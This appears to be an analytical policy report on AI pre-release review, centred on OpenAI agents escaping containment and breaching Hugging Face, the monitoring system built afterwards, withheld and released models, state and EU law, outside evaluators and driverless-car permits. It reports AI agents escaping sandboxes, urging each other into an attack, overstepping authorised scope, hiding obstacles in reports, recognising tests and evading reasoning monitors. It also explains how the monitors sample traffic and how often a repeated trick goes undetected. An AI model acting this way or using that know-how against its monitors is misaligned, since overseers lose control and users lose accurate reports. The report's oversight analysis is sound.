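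Isolation is less effective once staff start working with a model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, a model in internal deployment can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore monitors the model for attempts to bypass restrictions or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go.

This middle stage can expose failures that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI gave a few staff a model built to work on one problem for a long time. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. Anthropic learned much the same lesson from Mythos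 Preview, but only after giving far more of its staff access.

The strength of the reviews depends on who can block a release. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The advisory group therefore can't stop a model by itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions, and it also oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident. If the executives who want to launch a model disagree with the advisory group, the committee is the only check on them within this structure.

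The November announcement is vaguer. OpenAI wrote that it "may" review its determinations with the advisory group and that the committee may oversee them, which leaves open whether either body will consider a given model. The advisory group could sensibly skip a small experiment, but IM1 would also have looked like one because nobody planned to release it.

Another proposal would make the evidence more definite. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this a goal it is working towards, and admits that AI models are at present too unpredictable for the same rigour.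 Even a weak safety case would have helped in June if it had stated that agents could not reach the internet, because staff had already seen that this was false and the run would have lost its justification.

It is less clear who will write and check these documents. In September, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI had reorganised the staff who did this work. It noted one argument for the change, which is that people can file warnings with a central risk team and nobody acts on them. Something similar happened to the May warning about IM1. But if risk assessors are spread across the company, it becomes more important to name the person who must approve a model.

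### How fast OpenAI can now stop a model

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after July, and described the result in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four layers, and it applies the cheapest to the most traffic. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, explains how they fit together:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
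2. A second model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent goes through the full history and can run code to work out what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares that history with network logs before deciding whether to call a person.

Since the classifiers might overlook a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. This sampling catches repeated misbehaviour much more reliably than a single instance. If the classifiers always miss a certain trick and the second layer always recognises it, a model that uses the trick once has a 95% chance of going undetected. That chance falls to about 5% if the model uses it 59 times.

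OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July records. It raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI says it believes this would have left time to interrupt the agents before they could use outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

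The replay shows that the monitors can recognise this incident, which is the minimum they should be able to do. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and that no one has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved, so they were likely to do well on the replay.

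A real escape on 20 September is better evidence, because nobody knew it was coming. A model in training used a configuration fault to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. In July, 11 days had passed after an escape before a person looked into it.

OpenAI then halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. This was a much stronger response than the early July repair, which lasted two days and left the larger problem in place. By halting training, OpenAI also admitted that its containment was inadequate. It had already paused some training for two weeks over the summer to harden its research environments and test them with attacks, but a model still found a way out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After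 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after it had cut the models off from the internet.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch for acting on alarms. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch connects to every research job that runs a model, so the engineers on each project don't have to build their own shutdown. If the switch itself fails, the models stop too, so a fault in it can interrupt a lot of harmless research.

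The decision is now the slowest step. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If everyone meets those targets, output stops just over an hour after the concern surfaces. Under the formula given earlier, the harm during a response is proportional to the response's length. In this case the harm probably grows faster than that, since the agents kept building on each other's discoveries.

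The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable of these changes because it addresses what went wrong on 27 June. Responders had an alarm, found the cause and let the test run, even though they had a fast way to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop the test unless they could show that the alarm was false, which they couldn't have done because it was real. The rule will work less well if false alarms are common, because each one that staff can't clear in half an hour halts somebody's work, and responders would learn to clear alarms too quickly.

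OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In August the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The extra computing seems justified, given that OpenAI took 11 days to discover that its agents had escaped to the internet on 8 July, but a rival that skips monitoring can train more cheaply.

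### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It did not reliably stay within the scope that users had authorised, and it did not report well enough on the work it had done.

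Jain said that the model showed less "laziness" than its predecessors, meaning that it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and that there was a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope.

The furniture retailer's assistant shows why the two conflict. A clerk asks it to refund $350, but the payment system rejects anything above $200. An assistant that gives up too easily says it can't help, while a good one asks the clerk to get approval. An assistant that puts too much weight on finishing sends two payments of $175 and reports that the refund went through normally, which gets around the limit and hides it.

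The third assistant would score well on a test that counts finished tasks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks run into an obstacle of this kind. An older model gives up on 40 of them and breaks a rule in 1, while a newer model gives up on 20 and breaks a rule in 3. The newer model finishes about 20 more tasks, and most users would prefer it. It is fit for release only if those 20 tasks do more good than the two extra broken rules do harm. If the model can move money or change live systems, the harm is probably greater.

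Poor reporting makes every broken rule worse, because the user is often the only person in a position to notice.

In its statement, OpenAI gave no test scores or threshold and didn't say who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group would usually advise and leadership would decide. But that framework mainly covers catastrophic abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so OpenAI may have handled a fault in following instructions through another process. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a limit that OpenAI had set in advance or whether executives chose caution after seeing mixed results during a bad month.

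Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, holding the model back was still the right decision. Overstepping had caused the Hugging Face breach, and the company had just halted training because of another escape. The decision was also better than those OpenAI made in April 2025, when it launched a flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and in August 2026, when it released an update despite a worse score on self-harm. This time OpenAI stopped a launch because of a behavioural fault, even though the model had become more useful.

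OpenAI gave up fairly little by holding the model back, though, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and a replacement arrived seven weeks later. Holding back a model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a competitor would be a harder test of its pre-deployment review.

Independent experts mostly welcomed the news, in comments that the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected the next day. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the halt, since nobody would ask a carmaker to sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison slightly overstates the case against AI companies, because a carmaker can measure how often brakes fail and the public knows roughly what rate is acceptable. Baronchelli himself acknowledged that the information OpenAI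 had released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

His group's research has also found that the behaviour of interacting agents can't always be predicted by testing each one alone, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A model might stay within scope in every single-agent test and still join in when 20 others are already breaking the rules. In July, one agent hesitated over attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to go.

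Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned against training a model to do better on the tests it had failed, because the improvement may not carry over to anything else. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and argued that governments should set enforceable limits.

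### What supported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published its evidence in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Given OpenAI's reasons for withholding the previous version, a reader would look first for proof that the new model stayed within scope and reported honestly.

The results on scope are moderately reassuring. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.2 Astra then performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that resemble work by agents, so OpenAI had roughly returned to the standard of a model it already considered fit for release.

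According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

There are two possible explanations. GPT-6.1 Astra's reports may have been much worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which were only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra's. That would mean the review had forced OpenAI to fix the fault. Or OpenAI may have accepted a similar fault in November because it had added monitoring and other safeguards by then. That decision could be defensible, but it would mean OpenAI had changed its requirements for release. The summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra but doesn't give GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right.

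The rest of the evidence is mixed as well:

| Finding about GPT-6.2 Astra | Effect on the case for release |
|---|---|
| Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Supports it, if the tests predict real use |
| More signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra | Makes good test results less convincing |
| Better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests | Weakens a safeguard that OpenAI relies on after release |
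| Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular escape and sabotage attempts | Supports it for now |
| Weaker resistance to some attempts to get round its refusals | OpenAI adjusted the refusals, which partly fixed the problem |
| "Critical" ability in cybersecurity | Calls for stronger safeguards than most earlier models needed |

OpenAI responded to the last of these by limiting access to the riskiest abilities. Everyone could use the model, but only users with separate approval would get a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. This approach suits the danger better than a percentage rollout would.

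thezvi thinks OpenAI is losing ground even where the scores stayed level, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. That is a fair reading of the alignment results, and the evaluation awareness gives it some support. thezvi's further suspicion, that the model deliberately did badly on tests of biological knowledge, has less behind it. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress there, one outside group found large improvements and another found a mixture. Different tests could produce that disagreement without any deception by the model.

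OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, sets out some of these limits. It describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a weakness of the fixed tests. If a model often recognises these tests, records of what it did for OpenAI's staff during internal deployment should count for more, because they come from real work and the monitors now cover all internal use that involves tools.

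Outsiders have checked parts of this story. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report, and CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's technical findings. But for the first weeks, people at other AI companies were asking OpenAI for basic details such as the date of the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued the company, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number depends on what the state counts as an incident.

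ITPro also reports that Apollo Research, one of four outside groups now working inside OpenAI, will have access to selected unreleased models. If GPT-6.1 Astra is among them, Apollo could run the same tests on it and GPT-6.2 Astra to find out whether seven weeks of extra work had fixed the fault.

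## GPT-5.6: government approval of customers and the law on releases

OpenAI decided on its own to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but three months earlier it had restricted GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. From 26 June to 9 July 2026, only a small group of companies could use GPT-5.6, and OpenAI shared their names with the government. No statute required this, and the White House later denied that it had given OpenAI permission for anything.

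### The executive order of 2 June

The request followed President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

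Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft allowed for 90 days of government access instead of 30, and that some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and technology executives.

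The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, so the company and the government improvised.

### Who approved the customers

OpenAI had been briefing the government on GPT-5.6 for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but didn't expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 customers.

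According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which draws on reporting by The Information, the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies.

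OpenAI and the government described the arrangement more mildly in public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company submitted names and the government gave feedback. A White House official later told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

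The official was right about the executive order, which gave nobody the power to refuse a customer. OpenAI could have refused a voluntary request, but it had good reason to treat the feedback as binding. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls, which have legal force, to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from all its customers.

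The preview ended as informally as it began. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) also describes the decision as clearance by the Commerce Department. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, the date given in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The government had published no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet, so outsiders can't tell what would have made it fail.

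### What 13 days with 20 companies could reveal

The preview kept the model away from most potential attackers while testing continued, and the delay was short. But the preview provided almost no evidence about how the public would use the model. If one customer in 1,000 would use it for hacking, a random group of 20 customers would have only a 2% chance of including such a person, and a group the government had vetted would have a smaller chance.

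OpenAI had better uses for the time. Its outside testers kept trying to bypass the model's safeguards, and the partners could report whether those safeguards blocked legitimate security work, which a small trusted group can judge well.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not name the partners. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the government had favoured, say, hospitals and power companies over politically connected businesses.

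The restriction, under which officials checked customers, also did nothing about the more immediate danger from OpenAI's own testing. Agents in the ExploitGym test, some running GPT-5.6 Sol, began breaking into Hugging Face on 10 July, the day after the model's general release.

### Legal duties before a release

Congress has not required review, but three states and the European Union have imposed duties on developers. The thresholds in the table are set by the computation used to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations, or by the developer's revenue.

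| Law | What triggers the main duties | Internal use | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Covered for the larger developers | Receive reports and seek fines, but not veto a release |
| New York, RAISE Act | A large frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Covered through the developer's safety framework | Receive reports and seek fines, but not veto a release |
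| Illinois, SB 315 | A large frontier developer | Covered as far as the developer's framework deals with it | Rely on annual outside audits from 2028, with no veto |
| EU, AI Act | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Largely outside, if the model never reaches the EU market | Demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are roughly the risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Larger developers must follow their frameworks, so breaking a published safety promise can break the law. The framework must also cover internal use of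 models, and the developer regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks it has found from that use.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company but injured nobody, so it might not have qualified as a loss of control.

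New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was the part of the bill closest to a review gate, but legislators dropped it in later amendments.

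Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company carried out the reviews it promised, but an annual audit is too infrequent to screen each model before release. A company that releases a model every two months would release six between audits.

The European law gives officials the most power. Developers must test models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter normally send the European Commission's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They don't have to wait for approval, but the Commission can intervene afterwards.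 According to Compliance Hub, its enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than New York's $1 million.

The EU's duties apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market. A developer that plans to sell a model must also assess its risks during development, but the law may not cover a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

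Courts can sometimes stop practices that regulators can't, though usually after someone has been harmed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, for example. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored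 warnings about its own test.

### Voluntary testing by governments

The US and Britain both test models by agreement with the developers, and neither can block a release over a bad result. Such testing began before the GPT-5.6 preview. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both countries' institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

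Testers who get an early version of a model can report faults while there is still time to fix them. But the developer may train the model further after those tests, which can make the results misleading, so testers need the final version too.

The American centre, now called CAISSI because the administration prefers the term "superintelligence", is in a weak position. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. The UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on evaluation awareness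 and monitoring in December, including some that were unflattering to the companies.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and publishing the test results would be the simplest protection against political interference.

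The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. Keeping the hacking benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on it. But that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who decides.

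Trump and the heads of six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't establish a government auditor or a common way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could pass very different audits.

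According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls a month later. They will also aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least see whether a company has missed one of these deadlines.

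### What outside evaluators may see and publish

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Readers of such a report can't know what the company would have refused to approve.

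Anthropic offered better terms in October. It gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. If it does, METR may tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

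These terms don't apply to everyone. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish freely, while those at the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

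OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with different terms for each group.

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of staff | No prior approval, narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that subvert controls | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
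| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments centred on the largest reinforcement learning run | Independent findings within an agreed scope |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, prevent OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the fact. If it has no access to those logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo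 can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and approves in advance what Transluce can see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators disclosed these terms themselves, some of them in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. That seems fair, because a company that chooses who is interviewed can keep evaluators away from the one employee who knows what went wrong, even if it never censors what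 they write.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for dispute resolution and for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI also gives assessors access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro.

Outside reviewers with good access can still be too few to make full use of it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier lab, since reading its internal documents could take up most of their time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had a similar problem. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable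 than human researchers.

No evaluator at either company can stop a release, because the company decides whether to go ahead. Evaluators can publish a warning, which may embarrass the company or give a regulator evidence.

### Should approval be compulsory?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training. In his November essay, he proposed this along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview voluntarily, which supports part of his argument. The power to block training would also cover research models that a company never plans to release.

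On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government review of powerful AI models compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before first deploying it, and again after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to examine the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model if the government missed the deadline.

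Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace this, partly because private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances. The past six months support him. The US testing centre stopped publishing, the companies agreed to an accord with no penalties, and no outside evaluator gained the power to stop a release. OpenAI did restrict the GPT-5.6 preview when asked, but this was weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so it is little evidence of how companies would respond to a request they could safely refuse.

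Critics argue that requiring AI systems to pass government review before release would protect large companies from competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read the government's unpublished framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Review also takes up a larger share of a small company's staff time. If answering the government's questions occupies ten engineers for a month, a company with 5,000 engineers loses 0.2% of that month's engineering work, while a start-up with 20 loses half.

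Thresholds can solve much of this problem. The main duties in New York's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Publishing the rules would remove the advantage held by companies that have already read them. Open-weight models are harder to fit into such a system. Their release is irreversible, so pre-release review would have to be stricter for them, even when the developer is small.

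Political control is a more serious worry, because a government that can block dangerous models can also punish companies it dislikes. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Roytburg and Nolan that the US already had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics warned that companies would have no way to appeal a decision against them. Anthropic's experience is some evidence for these concerns. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The government later forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, although officials had reportedly raised no objection when the company told them about the planned release.

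The evidence that this was retaliation is only circumstantial. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days. These actions fit a government that was worried about hacking and unsure what to do. But without published criteria or written reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was honest or vindictive.

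This is at least as strong a reason for binding rules as against them. In June, officials gained influence over OpenAI's choice of customers without having to justify any decision. A statute could limit the grounds for their decisions to specified dangers, require written reasons and let a company appeal to a court. Regulators that issue permits for driverless cars similarly have to work within published rules. A statute wouldn't prevent all abuse, especially if the evidence were classified and the judge had to trust the NSA's account of it.

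Gottheimer and Lawler's deadline is another protection, because officials couldn't block a company by doing nothing. But if developers submit eight models in the same two months and the NSA can finish only five reviews, the other three can go on sale unreviewed. Without the deadline, those three companies would wait indefinitely. Congress would have to give the reviewers enough staff to avoid both outcomes. It currently gives the government's civilian testing centre $10 million a year.

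## Cruise and Waymo: expanding driverless cars by stages

California already requires driverless car companies to get the kind of government approval that Congress is debating for AI models. A company needs one permit before it removes the human driver, another before it charges passengers, and further approval before it expands into a new area. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both obtained all of these approvals. Cruise lost its driverless permits in October 2023, and Waymo lost access to the state's freeways in November 2026.

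### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. CPUC (2022) lists four kinds of passenger permit, each of which requires a matching DMV permit.

| DMV permit | CPUC permit | Safety driver | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
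| Testing with a driver | Drivered Pilot | Yes | No |
| Driverless testing | Driverless Pilot | No | No |
| Deployment | Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment | Driverless Deployment | No | Yes |

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over, and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. The minimum for ordinary cars is 50,000 miles in each phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), the safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't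 define.

The DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case, because 50,000 miles is very little driving. By the rule of three, a car that covers that distance without an injury crash could still have 60 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 3.8, according to the benchmark Waymo uses for its cities. A car would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

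Permits also set the conditions under which the cars may drive, which engineers call the operational design domain. These conditions and the size of the fleet limit exposure.

| Limit | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Waymo began its paid driverless service in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Keeps cars on streets the company knows |
| Hours | Cruise could at first charge fares only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Avoids the busiest traffic |
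| Weather | Neither company could drive in heavy fog or rain in 2022 | Avoids conditions that blind sensors |
| Road type and speed | Cruise had a limit of 30 mph in 2022 | Makes crashes less severe |
| Fleet size | The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023 | Reduces the number of miles driven |

The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so a car at 65 mph carries almost five times as much energy as one at 30 mph. A smaller fleet meets each hazard less often, but each car is just as likely to handle it badly.

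Waymo has expanded its paid driverless service three times since the CPUC first approved it in August 2023. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, records approvals for parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, San José in May 2025, and more of Northern and Southern California in August 2026. The CPUC gave the last approval almost nine months after the DMV gave its own.

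San Diego's transit agency protested that Waymo's cars could stop on its trolley tracks, and cited a power outage that had disrupted the cars in San Francisco. CPUC staff had asked Waymo how it handled such disruptions, but they rejected the protest, partly because safety on the road was the DMV's responsibility. The division of labour is reasonable, but it meant that a local agency had taken its safety concern to a body that couldn't rule on it.

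### Cruise's fall in 2023

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Both could already offer free driverless rides across the city, but being able to charge gave them a reason to run more cars. Commissioner John Reynolds said in the announcement that the state did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers (CPUC, 2023). The CPUC had checked whether the applications met its licensing rules, which didn't require that comparison.

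A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the car's passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. That roughly halved the expected number of crashes per day, but the remaining cars still had an undiscovered fault.

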